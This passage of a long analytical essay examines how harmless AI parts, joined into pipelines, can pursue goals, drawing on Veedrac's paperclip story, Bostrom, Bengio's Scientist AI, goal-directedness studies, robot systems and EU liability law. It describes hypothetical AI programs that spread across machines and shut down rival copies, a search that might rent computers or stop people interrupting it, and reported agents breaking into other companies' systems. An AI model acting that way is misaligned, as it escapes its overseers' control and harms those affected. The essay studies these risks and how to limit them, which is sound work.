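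His main example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell shares within fractions of a second. No firm can involve many people in trades that fast and stay profitable, and when the software goes wrong, as it did at the trading firm Knight Capital, staff may not find the problem before the losses mount. He also describes "advanced chess", in which a person plays with a computer's help. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves. Later they mainly picked among the computers' suggestions, and from around 2007 human errors, such as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games. In such cases the human no longer makes the system safer, and people who only confirm a machine's choices lose the skill to correct them.

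The same essay also argues that agents can become more intelligent than tools, because an agent can run experiments, look things up and choose which data to learn from, whereas a tool has to learn from whatever people give it. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose to do nothing except give advice, so with enough data it should never do worse than a tool. That holds for performance on the task, but it leaves out the harm from mistaken actions, which only an agent can take.

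Amdahl's law also explains why the pressure varies so much. If the robots need eight hours to carry out a plan, removing the manager shortens the day's work by only about 6 per cent. A cold store can therefore keep its supervision and lose little speed, whereas a trading firm has to choose between the two. Gwern accepts that regulation, or fear of rare disasters and of many systems failing at once, may slow or stop the adoption of agents, although he thinks the pressure to adopt them will always exist.

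The systems firms were building in 2025 looked more like the cold store than the trading floor. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners about 86 AI agents in production or pilot use. Of these agents, 68 per cent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and over 90 per cent served people directly instead of passing their results to other software. Organisations deliberately limited what their agents could do in order to keep control of them, because reliability was their hardest problem. Yet 59 per cent of the agents combined more than one model, so combining several AI parts was already normal even though most agents ran only briefly without a person. The sample leaned towards the researchers' own professional networks, and they present it as a picture of leading practice, not an estimate of how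 common each design is.

Surveys from 2026 seem to disagree. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reported in July that AI agents were allowed to look things up but not take actions at every wholesale firm in its study, 90 per cent of the retailers and 85 per cent of the construction firms. Help Net Security's *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (2026) describes a survey of companies' IT operations in which 77 per cent of respondents said their organisation was reluctant to let AI make an operational decision without human approval.

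*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reported that 70 per cent of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, while only 49 per cent could audit everything the agents did. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Help Net Security, 2026) covered 3,600 decision-makers at companies with revenue above 500 million dollars. For each of five kinds of AI, more than half said their teams' systems could either act within set rules without routine review or finish whole processes with no human approval.

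Much of the disagreement probably comes from the questions. A chatbot that tells customers the opening hours acts "within set rules without routine review", but it isn't comparable to a robot with a bank login. The trend isn't clear either. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) compared two surveys of organisations that use autonomous agents. In July, 75 per cent either let agents change live software based on automated tests alone or planned to within a year. In August the figure was 56 per cent. The fall might reflect that summer's news of AI agents breaking into other companies' systems, or just different respondents.

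Together, these figures support a weak version of the fourth premise. Many large firms let AI do some things without approval, but there is little sign that they let it freely choose business plans and carry them out.

The human step can also disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. Before August 2026, users started a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions in a mode that skipped all permission requests. Anthropic then made the automatic check the default on several plans, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reported from an earlier Anthropic study that people give Claude Code more autonomy as they gain experience with it.

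Sometimes nobody has designed the connection. The research arm of Salt Security, a company that sells protection against such problems, surveyed more than 380 security and technology professionals. Of these, 77 per cent said their agents chained actions across other agents and tools in sequences that no single team had planned. Only 17.5 per cent could automatically stop an agent that began to behave unexpectedly, according to ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own*.

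Firms' willingness to pay for reliability and control offers limited reassurance, because they mostly pay to avoid their own losses. Suppose the manager's review costs 50 dollars a plan, and in every thousand plans she prevents one mistake that would have cost the firm 200,000 dollars. She saves the firm 200 dollars a plan, so it keeps her. If a new scorer makes a tenth as many such mistakes, she saves only 20 dollars a plan, less than her review costs, and the firm has a reason to let her go. The coolant plan doesn't count as a mistake in this calculation. When she rejects it, her best decision of the year looks like a loss to the firm, equal to the difference between 118,000 dollars and whatever the next plan earns.

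### A request for paperclips

The warehouse firm bought an executor and connected it on purpose. In Veedrac's *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), which combines a short story with an argument, the suggestion to build the agent comes from the adviser.

The adviser is a language model that predicts text. It has no wants and no memory between requests, and each reply involves no more than about ten seconds of human thought. Its owner has read the arguments about dangerous AI and has carefully avoided all the dangers described in them. He needs a lot of paperclips by the next day and asks the model for the best way to get them. It tells him to buy them online. He asks for a better way, and it replies with a short program to run on his computer.

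The program prompts the same model for a list of ideas for getting paperclips. For each idea, it prompts the model for code that carries the idea out, then runs that code. The owner reads and understands the program, and decides not to run it because it might send thousands of emails or place a dozen orders.

Veedrac considers what might have happened if he had. The program might have crashed. (As printed, it misspells a variable name, so it would have prompted the model for code to implement a blank suggestion.) It might have bought too many paperclips. Or one of the many copies of the model might have detected that the effort was badly coordinated and output a suggestion to keep track of the remaining time, and another copy might have rewritten the main program to do so. In this last scenario, further improvements follow, the programs spread across the owner's other machines, and one branch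 starts keeping a database and shuts down the less organised ones. By then the programs together are pursuing paperclips with an ability that no single reply from the model had.

Veedrac's explanation is that the model was good at answering questions, and a program that acts is a very good answer to the question of how to get paperclips. The model had no goal of becoming an agent. If the owner forbids the model to call itself, it can recommend calling another model. The part that acts can be a few badly written scripts. On this view, the danger comes from "optimality", or how close an answer is to the best possible one, and an agent is merely a convenient way of using it.

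The program is cruder than the warehouse pipeline. The model is the proposer and the line that runs the code is the executor, but there is no scorer or selector because the program tries every idea on the list. Training the model to give good answers has already done some of the scoring and selecting.

In the comments on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, one reader summarised its message as "agency is orthogonal to optimization power", meaning that how strongly a system acts on goals is independent of how good it is at finding ways to reach them. Veedrac called that a reasonable takeaway, but another commenter called it "clearly false for any reasonable definitions of agency and optimization power". Veedrac replied that working out the steps of a plan is a different skill from carrying them out or wanting them carried out. The critic answered that anyone carrying out a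 plan has to keep thinking along the way, so it is misleading to imagine all the thinking coming before the agency. He granted that only one line of code separates an adviser from an agent when ability is unlimited, but thought that this limiting case confuses people about realistic systems. Veedrac pointed out that the program in the story does think along the way, because it gets each action from the model when it needs one. The critic then admitted that he hadn't read the story closely, but maintained his objection.

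Veedrac is right that intelligence and agency can come from different parts, and that the part supplying the agency can be trivial, as in the warehouse. But the critic is right that the two are not independent in the system as a whole. In the ten-step plan above, the same proposer and scorer succeeded 35 per cent of the time without a loop and 90 per cent with one. Gwern's argument that a system learns more when it can act also counts against independence. The story would be more accurate without the word "orthogonal", and would lose little.

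The step from the short program to a self-improving swarm is a weaker part of the story. It requires hundreds of pieces of generated code to work together, and the only support for this is the claim that a sufficiently capable model could manage it. One commenter asked how a model with no concept of itself could detect that it was part of a badly coordinated agent. The reply was that the program's own requests to the model would include this information, which is plausible, but only once some copy has written such requests.

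Another commenter, whose point has aged best, noted that programmers were already connecting an earlier language model to their computers' command lines. He predicted that if a model like the one in the story existed, someone would run its code. Veedrac thought this was the wrong lesson, because the earlier model was no threat to humanity and text can affect the world in many other ways. Still, the owner in the story is safe only because he stops to read the program, and Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests.

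### Who answers for the river

When every part is sound and the whole does harm, the natural suspect is whoever joined the parts, and European law largely agrees.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places most of its duties on the "provider" of a high-risk system. If a firm changes the purpose of a system sold for ordinary use so that the system becomes high-risk, the firm becomes the provider. The original supplier must give the firm information and technical help, unless it had clearly ruled out that kind of use. A provider must also have written agreements with its component suppliers about the information and access it needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components don't need such agreements, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it, stop it and stay aware of the temptation to rely on it automatically.

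Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. The list includes recruitment, credit scoring and the safety of water and electricity supplies, but not choosing business plans for a cold store. The warehouse pipeline might therefore fall outside these duties until it started, for example, to assign work to employees according to their individual behaviour. However, since 2 August 2025, companies that release new general-purpose models have already had to document the models' abilities and limits for firms that build them into other systems.

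The new Product Liability Directive, also from 2024, deals with compensation after harm has occurred. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market or enter service after that date. Software counts as a product. Injured people don't have to prove that anyone was careless, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injury. Where technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely. That could matter a good deal, since only 12.5 per cent of respondents in ITPro's report said they could consistently trace their agents' actions from instruction to outcome.

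A firm that builds a product for its own use counts as its manufacturer, so the warehouse firm would probably be liable for the whole pipeline. The supplier of a component is liable only if the component was defective and made the finished product defective, and it can escape liability by showing that the defect came from the finished product's design. This protects the maker of the scorer, whose forecast was accurate, but not completely, because courts must judge a product partly by its reasonably foreseeable use and by the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to connect to it. A supplier who knows that half its customers attach the scorer to robots may struggle to argue that it only sold forecasts. If several companies are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, and no contract between the companies can remove that right.

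The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to data and property that people don't use solely for work. A family that falls ill from the water could claim compensation under it, but a fishing company that lost its catch, or anyone acting on behalf of the river, would have to rely on other laws. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to help people bring fault-based claims over AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

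The foreseeability rule gives the suppliers a practical reason to add what their manuals leave out. If the scorer's instructions stated that somebody must judge each plan before anything carries it out, a firm that connected the scorer directly to the robots would find it much harder to blame the scorer.

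## Whether capable parts can stay free of goals

The fifth premise is that parts can be accurate enough for all this without having goals of their own. With a weak proposer and a weak scorer, the warehouse system can poison a river but cannot disable a country's courts. A proposer able to write a workable plan for disabling the courts might have acquired goals of its own, in which case the danger would come from one supplier's product rather than from how the firm joined the parts.

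### Plans that nobody can list

Karnofsky's seven-line program chooses its actions from a ready-made list of every possible action. Yudkowsky objected in a 2012 reply that a planner could never work through such a list. A 200-word plan drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words can take $10^{800}$ forms. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but skipping the gibberish takes a more sophisticated program than one that just reads down a list.

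Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a harmless adviser, doesn't check every route. Yudkowsky said that to write such a program he would start from A*, a standard search method. For each partial route, A* adds the distance driven so far to an estimate of the distance left, and it always extends the route with the lowest total. If the estimate is never too high, A* returns the shortest route. A faster version inflates the estimate by, say, 50%, and may return a route up to 50% longer than the shortest one. The details of the method then determine which of the acceptable routes it returns.

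Yudkowsky's main example was the Rubik's Cube, where the goal is simple and a computer can predict the result of any move exactly. The cube has about 43 quintillion positions, so a computer checking a billion a second would need about 1,400 years to get through them all. By his account, researchers took fifteen years to prove that some position needs at least twenty moves, and another fifteen to produce a program that solves any position in twenty or fewer. Their inborn planning ability was not enough, so they had to study the deep structure of the puzzle, invent a new procedure and run it on a cluster of computers. A planner that improved on their result would have to do original research in computer science and write its own code, and planning for a business is much harder than solving a cube.

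So a strong proposer can't be a simple list-maker. It also influences the result more than a weak one does, because the winning plan depends partly on which plans the proposer tends to generate. But the cube example shows only that good planning takes clever search. A cube-solving program searches cleverly without having any aim for the world around it. It tests only whether its moves solve the cube, and it would print the same moves even if nobody ever carried them out.

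Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a sufficiently sophisticated search may have to plan how to search, including which areas to explore first, what data to gather and how to use the available computing power. Such a plan is about the real world, since that is where the data and the computers are. The software might therefore arrive at a plan that begins with getting more computers or stopping people from interrupting it.

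Suppose the warehouse's proposer has one hour to write its plans. If it can only decide which paragraph to draft next, managing its time well is harmless. If it can also open web pages and rent computers on the firm's account, the best way to produce a good list by the deadline may be to rent many computers. Bostrom's point is only that this could happen. Whether it does depends on what the search can reach and on how the supplier made the proposer. In his debate with Ngo, Yudkowsky doubted whether training would produce a planner with no aims about its own situation.

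### When a forecast makes itself true

The scorer looks safer, because it only outputs numbers. But people act on numbers. Suppose the warehouse's bank reads the scorer's forecast of the chance that the firm will go bankrupt this year. If the forecast is above 30 per cent, the bank calls in its loan, and the firm then goes bankrupt 99 times in 100. Otherwise the bank does nothing, and the firm goes bankrupt 5 times in 100. Write $p$ for the forecast and $f(p)$ for the chance of bankruptcy once the bank has read it. The forecast is accurate when

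$$p = f(p)$$

Both 5 per cent and 99 per cent satisfy this, so an honest scorer could report either, and the firm's survival depends on which one it reports.

A common measure of a forecaster's error is the logarithmic loss, which averages

$$-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

when the forecast is accurate. That comes to about 0.20 for the 5 per cent forecast and 0.06 for the 99 per cent one, because near-certain events are easier to predict. A supplier who released several versions of the scorer and kept the one with the best record would therefore tend to keep the version that bankrupts its customers. Nobody at the supplier would have to intend this, and no version would need a goal for the selection to begin.

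What matters is whether the effects of a forecast can feed back into the choice of forecaster:

| How the supplier trains or picks the scorer | Does this reward forecasts for their effects? |
|---|---|
| On a fixed archive of past cases | No, because nothing the scorer outputs can change the archive |
| On new records every month, including cases its own forecasts affected | Not directly, though the scorer can get stuck on a self-fulfilling forecast |
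| By comparing the accuracy of several versions after release | Yes |
| By rewarding it for later results, such as profit or long-run accuracy | Yes, and over a longer period |

In the second row, a scorer that starts by predicting a 99 per cent chance of bankruptcy leads the bank to call in loans. The records then fill up with bankruptcies, and retraining confirms the prediction. If the scorer starts at 5 per cent, retraining confirms that figure instead. The process doesn't favour either result. In the last row, it does favour some results over others, and a program rewarded for long-run accuracy could do well by making the world more predictable.

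One remedy is to ask how likely bankruptcy would be if nobody ever read the forecast. That question has a single answer. Here it is 5 per cent, and it stays true after the bank reads it. But if the answer were 35 per cent, the bank would read it and call in the loan, and the real chance would jump to 99 per cent, so the forecast would be correct only for the case where nobody read it.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

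The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for premise five in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They propose a system called Scientist AI, which would explain the world and answer questions about it. They argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, affordances (ways to act on the world) and goal-directedness. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have very few affordances and no goals.

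It has two parts. The world model generates theories of what causes what, and gives each a probability according to how simple it is and how well it explains the data. The inference machine, a neural network, then answers questions by averaging over the theories:

$$P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_T P(T \mid x, D)\; P(y \mid x, T)$$

Here $D$ is the data, $x$ the circumstances in the question, $y$ the possible answer and $T$ a theory. Suppose one theory of how coolant affects fish has a probability of 0.7 and predicts a 10 per cent chance that the fish in the river die. The only other theory has a probability of 0.3 and predicts an 80 per cent chance. The overall probability that the fish die is $0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.8$, or 31 per cent. Nobody could sum over all the theories in practice, so the network learns to approximate the sum.

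The design also separates what people write from what is true. An ordinary language model learns to continue text as people would, and people write to persuade and to protect themselves. Scientist AI would treat "someone wrote that the river is clean" as an event to explain. The explanation might be that the river is clean, or that the writer owns a factory upstream.

Bengio and colleagues give several conditions that should keep agency out:

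- The training objective depends on a fixed set of data and never on events in the outside world.
- Each question has one correct probability, so the system has no room to pick an answer for its effects. This fails if the question assumes something impossible, and the system should then refuse to answer.
- Users can ask what would happen if the answer had no influence on the world.
- The system keeps no memory from one question to the next.
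- A theory with a hidden agenda written into it is longer, and longer theories start with lower probabilities. Ten extra bits of instructions divide a theory's starting probability by 1,024.

They make a fine distinction between predicting and preferring. They say a classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities has no goal, but one whose designer counts mistakes about one category twice has a preference. By that standard, the warehouse's scorer could be goal-free if its supplier trained it for accuracy on old accounts.

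The proposer is harder to fit into the scheme. Scientist AI is meant to help design experiments, but Bengio and colleagues face Yudkowsky's problem that nobody can list all the possible experiments. They propose training a separate generator to suggest experiments in proportion to the information each is expected to yield. If three experiments were expected to yield 1, 2 and 5 units of information, a generator that matched these proportions exactly would suggest them 12.5, 25 and 62.5 per cent of the time. The inference machine calculates the expected information, so the generator never gets a reward from the real world. People carry out the experiments.

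A supplier could presumably build a business proposer in the same way, by training a generator on the scorer's predicted dollars. The proposer would be capable and would have trained without interacting with the world, but millions of simulated attempts would have shaped it to find whatever makes money. Bengio and colleagues warn that asking for plans of action could bring back the risks of instrumental goals even without a formal reward. Premise five is therefore easier to believe about the scorer than about the proposer.

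In July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues expressed part of the proposal mathematically in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* and stated its central condition more exactly. Training must be "consequence-invariant", meaning that it never rewards, ranks or selects a predictor for what happens when people use its answers. This excludes reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with a reward) on real-world results. It also excludes choosing between versions by their accuracy after release, the third row of the table above. A later version may learn from what happened after an earlier one gave its answers, but only by treating it as more recorded events to explain.

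They also treat self-fulfilling forecasts differently. The predictor would separately estimate how likely the bank is to go bankrupt if the report says 5 per cent and if it says 99 per cent. Either forecast would be accurate if reported, and ordinary code, rather than the network, chooses between them by a written rule that people can audit.

Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose chance of causing a given serious harm, even with a safety check on its answers, is above a set limit. In simplified notation,

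$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

To find $R$, group all the predictors that training could start from by how large their error is, and take the highest share of dangerous ones in any group. $C$ is the most that training can multiply this share. If $R$ were $10^{-30}$ and training could make dangerous predictors a million times more common, the chance would be at most $10^{-24}$. (These figures are invented.)

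The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions of $C$ and $R$, so the important question is whether both are small. The argument for a small $R$ is that a difficult harm would require the predictor to underestimate danger on many separate questions in a coordinated way, which few predictors would do by accident. The argument for a small $C$ is that training never receives a signal about consequences, so nothing in it directly favours dangerous predictors. Both arguments are plausible, but they don't measure either quantity. $R$ describes networks roughly like those found by drawing settings at random until the error is low. In an online discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one commenter mentioned this method as something few people would consider safer than ordinary training.

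Another worry is that training might produce an inner optimiser, a process inside the network that pursues a goal outside the training objective. Bengio and colleagues answer that such a process would either show up in the system's explanations for its answers or have to keep up the same rare pattern of coordinated errors. They concede that the network could hold beliefs it cannot express in words. Their guarantee is also relative to what the data supports, so it doesn't cover honest mistakes about hazards that the data doesn't reveal. Much of the argument also relies on turning raw text into records of who said what, and so far that process has a list of requirements but no finished algorithm.

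### What scaffolding puts back

A common objection to Scientist AI is that people can turn it into an agent with a little code. Bengio and colleagues describe doing this by repeatedly asking the system what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carrying out the answers and feeding the results back in. A critic in the discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* thought this could easily happen by accident, as soon as the answers had a consistent way to affect the world. The critic's example was a program that grades chess moves, which becomes a chess player if somebody treats its grades as moves, even though the program itself hasn't changed.

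One defender of the proposal replied that the danger depends on how a system's outputs are selected. In this view, an agent's outputs are dangerous because they are selected to bring about a result, so they would change if people responded to them differently, while an oracle's answers depend only on whether they are true. The defender denied that an oracle becomes as much of an agent as any other system once people act on its answers, but agreed that a scaffolded loop could in principle produce dangerous agency as easily as long training by trial and error.

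The warehouse example shows why both sides can be right. The scorer alone passes the defender's test because its figures don't depend on what the firm does with them, but the four products together fail it. The pipeline is an example of a possibility another commenter raised, that an oracle trained only for truth could steer the world when somebody used it in a very straightforward way, such as copying its suggested code into a robot.

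The reply has some force as an objection to Scientist AI, but it supports the pipeline argument. It assumes the predictor has no goals, as premise five requires, and adds that the assembled system pursues one anyway, as premise two claims. If Bengio's project succeeds, it will produce an accurate scorer with no harmful aim, which anyone could put into a warehouse. The 2026 theorem offers no protection in that case. Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantees do not rule out using the predictor inside an agentic system, and they leave the safety of such systems to other work. Some of that work uses the predictor as a gate. In *AI Safety* (2026), it forecasts the consequences of actions that an agentic scaffold proposes, and the system compares the forecasts with safety limits before acting (covered in "Ways to make the combined system safer").

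Other critics dispute premise five itself. To predict what people and companies will do over long periods, a network has to learn how agents get what they want, and it might apply that knowledge to its own position. Several world models might also fit the data equally well, which would leave a very capable system some freedom in its answers after all. Training without feedback from results may also need far more computing power to reach the same ability. If more computing power itself makes agency more likely, some of the benefit would be lost, though nobody has measured the net effect.

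### What laboratories build instead

According to Bengio and colleagues, the leading AI companies have concentrated on general-purpose agents that plan and act across nearly all the tasks people do, rather than on goal-free predictors. A language model is not goal-directed in their sense after its first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Later stages reward it for answers that people rate highly or for completing tasks. The defender in the 2025 discussion put this later training partway along a scale. Systems trained only on whether their outputs are correct are near the bottom, and at the top is a hypothetical system trained for years on a company's share price, taking many actions a second. Current language models sit several steps below the top because their tasks are shorter and less closely tied to the outside world. Longer tasks move them up the scale, and the agents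 that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were working in large numbers on a long task.

How goal-directed the resulting models are is a separate question, and researchers have begun to measure it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses the abilities it has towards a goal it has been given:

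$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of its abilities} - \text{random result}}$$

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of four blocks. Choosing blocks at random would give 15 centimetres on average, and full use of the model's abilities would give 17. The model reaches 16.5, which is 1.5 of the 2 centimetres between those figures, so it scores 0.75. A weak model that uses all of its ability can score 1, well above a much more capable model that uses little of its own.

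Everitt and colleagues tested each model on the parts of the job separately to estimate its abilities. Each measurement of a block was slightly wrong, so accuracy required measuring each block several times. All the models they compared took fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block more than once, but it measured each only once and built a poor pair of towers. Most of the models, which came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

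This is modest support for premise five, since it suggests that ability and drive can vary separately. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building towers to specification but did no better than other models when it also had to plan them. But a model that doesn't use its full ability on a task may still be pursuing other goals, such as keeping its answers short, and the tests cover only the goal in the prompt. The tests date from March and April 2025, and the results leave out the reasoning models of the time, which kept inventing the test environment's replies.

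Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. Behaviour alone can mislead, because a model may fail through lack of ability, or pass a test because passing serves some other aim. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, move through mazes of up to 15 by 15 squares, and trained a second network to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The reconstruction was imprecise, but it usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 58 per cent on average were right in the reconstructed one. Some would match by luck, since there are only four possible moves, but the result suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate internal representation of the maze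 rather than from a failure to pursue the goal.

The same model sometimes pursued objects it had not been asked to get. When the maze contained a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned from its training texts that keys lead to progress in games. A proposer with a similar habit might keep listing plans to acquire warehouses, whatever the firm had asked for. Such habits are still difficult to find by inspection. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity, its choice of moves changed only under some kinds of intervention, so they could not establish that the map they had reconstructed guided its moves.

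A firm that wanted a dollar scorer today would probably rent a language model that a laboratory had trained to finish long tasks, rather than wait for a Scientist AI. The firm would instruct the model only to forecast profits accurately. But neither the firm nor, with present methods, the laboratory could reliably check whether the model had any other aims.

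## What systems built this way have done

Robotics laboratories and software firms already combine proposers, scorers, selectors and executors, usually because connecting existing parts is cheaper than training a new system for every job. None of the systems below fully matches the warehouse, because the robots choose from short lists of actions and the systems that handle money keep most of the pipeline inside a single language model. Still, they allow several of the premises to be checked against real events.

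### A kitchen robot with 551 skills

A system similar to the warehouse's loop was working in an office kitchen in 2022. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, a Google system that lets a wheeled, one-armed robot respond to requests such as "I spilled my drink, can you help?" A language model alone might suggest using a vacuum cleaner even if the robot doesn't have one.

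SayCan's proposer was a fixed list. The researchers drew up 551 skills, each with a short description such as "find a sponge", and used those that the robot performed best or that combined well into longer tasks. The scorer had two halves. A language model called PaLM estimated how likely each skill was to be the right next step for the request. A value function, a program that had learned how often each skill succeeds, estimated how likely the robot was to complete it in the present scene. The selector multiplied the two estimates and took the highest product:

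$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; P(\pi \text{ is the right step} \mid \text{request}) \times P(\pi \text{ succeeds} \mid \text{scene})$$

where $\pi$ is a skill. The robot, as executor, performed the winning skill. The program then added that skill to the list of steps so far and ran the loop again, until the option "done" scored highest.

Suppose somebody has spilled a drink and the sponge is on another counter. With invented numbers, PaLM might give "pick up the sponge" 0.5 and "find a sponge" 0.4, while the value function gives them 0.1 and 0.9 because no sponge is within reach. Multiplying the two scores for each action gives 0.05 and 0.36, so the robot looks for the sponge first.

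Ahn and colleagues tried 101 requests in a mock kitchen and asked three people to judge each result. The system chose a correct series of skills for 84 per cent of the requests and carried out 74 per cent successfully. The figures were 81 and 60 per cent in the real kitchen. Only 67 per cent of the plans were correct without the value function, and 70 per cent were correct when another language model, FLAN, replaced PaLM. About two thirds of the errors came from the language model, which often stopped too early, for example after fetching one of two objects. It also had trouble with "bring me a snack that isn't an apple".

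SayCan is good evidence for the second premise, that joined parts can steer towards an outcome none of them aims at. PaLM had learned to predict text and had no experience of robots, and the value function had learned only which skills succeed. The combined system fetched a sponge for a spill. Its goal came from the sentence somebody typed, and a different sentence would have given it a different goal without changing any part.

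SayCan is much weaker evidence about harm. Neither of the two estimates it multiplies measures harm, so a dangerous skill that fitted the request and was easy to perform could have scored highest. But the available skills were things like moving groceries, opening drawers and driving to a counter, so about the worst choice was to bring the wrong snack. SayCan also picked one skill at a time. Ten skills in a row allow roughly $10^{27}$ sequences, and SayCan never compared whole sequences by their results, unlike the warehouse's selector, which compares whole plans.

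### Steering an arm by comparing forecasts

PaLM's estimates depended on text that people wrote with purposes in mind. A system from Meta has a scorer that is closer to a pure forecaster. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video to predict hidden parts of each clip. They then added a smaller network that predicts how a scene will change if a robot arm makes a given movement. They trained this network on less than 62 hours of robot arm recordings, which included successes and failures with no labels to tell them apart, and gave it no reward for completing a task.

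These conditions are close to the ones Bengio and colleagues set for a predictor without goals: a fixed archive and no reward for consequences. This predictor is far less capable than the one they have in mind, but it has been used to move real objects.

To use it, somebody supplies a photograph of the desired result, such as a cup in the robot's gripper. The system then repeats four steps:

1. The proposer draws 800 possible movements at random.
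2. The scorer forecasts the scene after each movement and measures how far that forecast is from the photograph.
3. The selector keeps the movements with the closest forecasts and has the proposer draw new ones near them. After ten rounds it returns the average of the movements that remain.
4. The executor, a robot arm, makes that movement, and a camera takes a new picture.

In symbols, the system looks for the movement

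$$a^* = \arg\min_{a}\; \lVert P(a, z) - z_g \rVert_1$$

where $z$ is the present scene as a long list of numbers, $P(a,z)$ is the forecast for movement $a$, $z_g$ is the photograph in the same form, and the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. It takes the lowest value instead of the highest because a small distance is a good result.

This system works almost like Karnofsky's seven-line program, but it ends by moving an arm instead of displaying a report. The goal is a photograph that was not part of the predictor's training. Replacing the photograph redirects the arm, just as replacing the dollar scorer with the tree scorer redirected the warehouse.

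Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data, with ten attempts at each task in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a model that learned by imitating recorded movements.

| Task | Search with forecasts | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and put it somewhere else | 80% | 15% |
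| Pick up a box and put it somewhere else | 65% | 10% |

Each figure comes from only twenty attempts, so the smaller differences mean little, but the search clearly did better at handling objects. Its forecasts were rough. In one test, the movement with the best forecast was about half as long as the correct one. The arm still reached its goal because it took a new picture and planned again after every movement.

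The researchers limited each movement to about 13 centimetres, which kept the search to movements the model could forecast fairly well. The training data contained few longer movements, so forecasts about them were less reliable, and a selector tends to pick options that the scorer overrates (the optimiser's curse). For pick-and-place tasks, people also supplied two intermediate photographs, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. The model could not plan that far ahead alone, because forecasting errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length.

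Of the systems in this section, this one probably supports the first two premises best. Nobody trained a goal into its predictor, its search is ordinary code, and the whole system moves a physical arm towards a chosen result. It provides almost no evidence about the fifth premise, which concerns much more capable parts. The warehouse's scorer forecasts a year of business, while this system's predictor is reliable only for about a hand's breadth of movement, and the system needs 16 seconds of computing for each action.

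### Planners that leave the movement to something else

Many newer robots use a language model to choose actions and another program to control movement. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026), many humanoid robots now use one AI model to plan and a second to turn each step into motor commands.

Building such a system can take little engineering. For a small system called *RACAS*, Ashley, Przepióra and colleagues (March 2026) connected the same set of language models to a wheeled robot, a robotic arm and an underwater vehicle. One model, the Controller, writes a question about the surroundings, and other models examine the camera images and generate a written answer. The Controller then writes out its reasoning and outputs one command, and another model updates a written memory. Moving the system to a new robot requires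 no retraining. An engineer writes a description of the robot's body, a list of its commands and a description of the task.

The engineer's short list of commands serves as the proposer. The wheeled robot has four commands (forward, backward, rotate left and rotate right), the underwater vehicle has six and the arm has nine. The Controller is both scorer and selector, but it weighs the options in words, so an inspector has no numerical scores to read. The robot is the executor.

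The tasks were to find or approach an object. Over 30 runs, the arm needed an average of 9.6 commands to bring a fire extinguisher into view of a camera. Randomly chosen commands took 22.1 on average, and someone who already knew where the extinguisher was would have needed at least 3. The real wheeled robot needed 25.8 commands to drive up to one, where 7 would have been enough. The robots spent most of their time searching and headed almost straight for the object once it was in view. The system judged distance poorly, so it was sometimes overconfident about collisions and sometimes too cautious.

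Ashley and colleagues tried random commands only where this was safe, so not on the real wheeled robot or the underwater vehicle. Choosing from a very short list of commands can therefore still cause harm, since "forward" is a bad command for a heavy machine in front of a wall. The short list does limit the damage to what the machine can do by driving into things.

The most advanced planner of this kind with published results is Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics ER 2, released on 30 July 2026. Parada (2026) describes in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* how the planner observes a room, works out the steps of a task and tracks progress, while a separate model moves the robot's body. Tasks can last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. In the previous year's version, the planner gave the movement model an instruction in plain language for each step (Google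 DeepMind, 2025).

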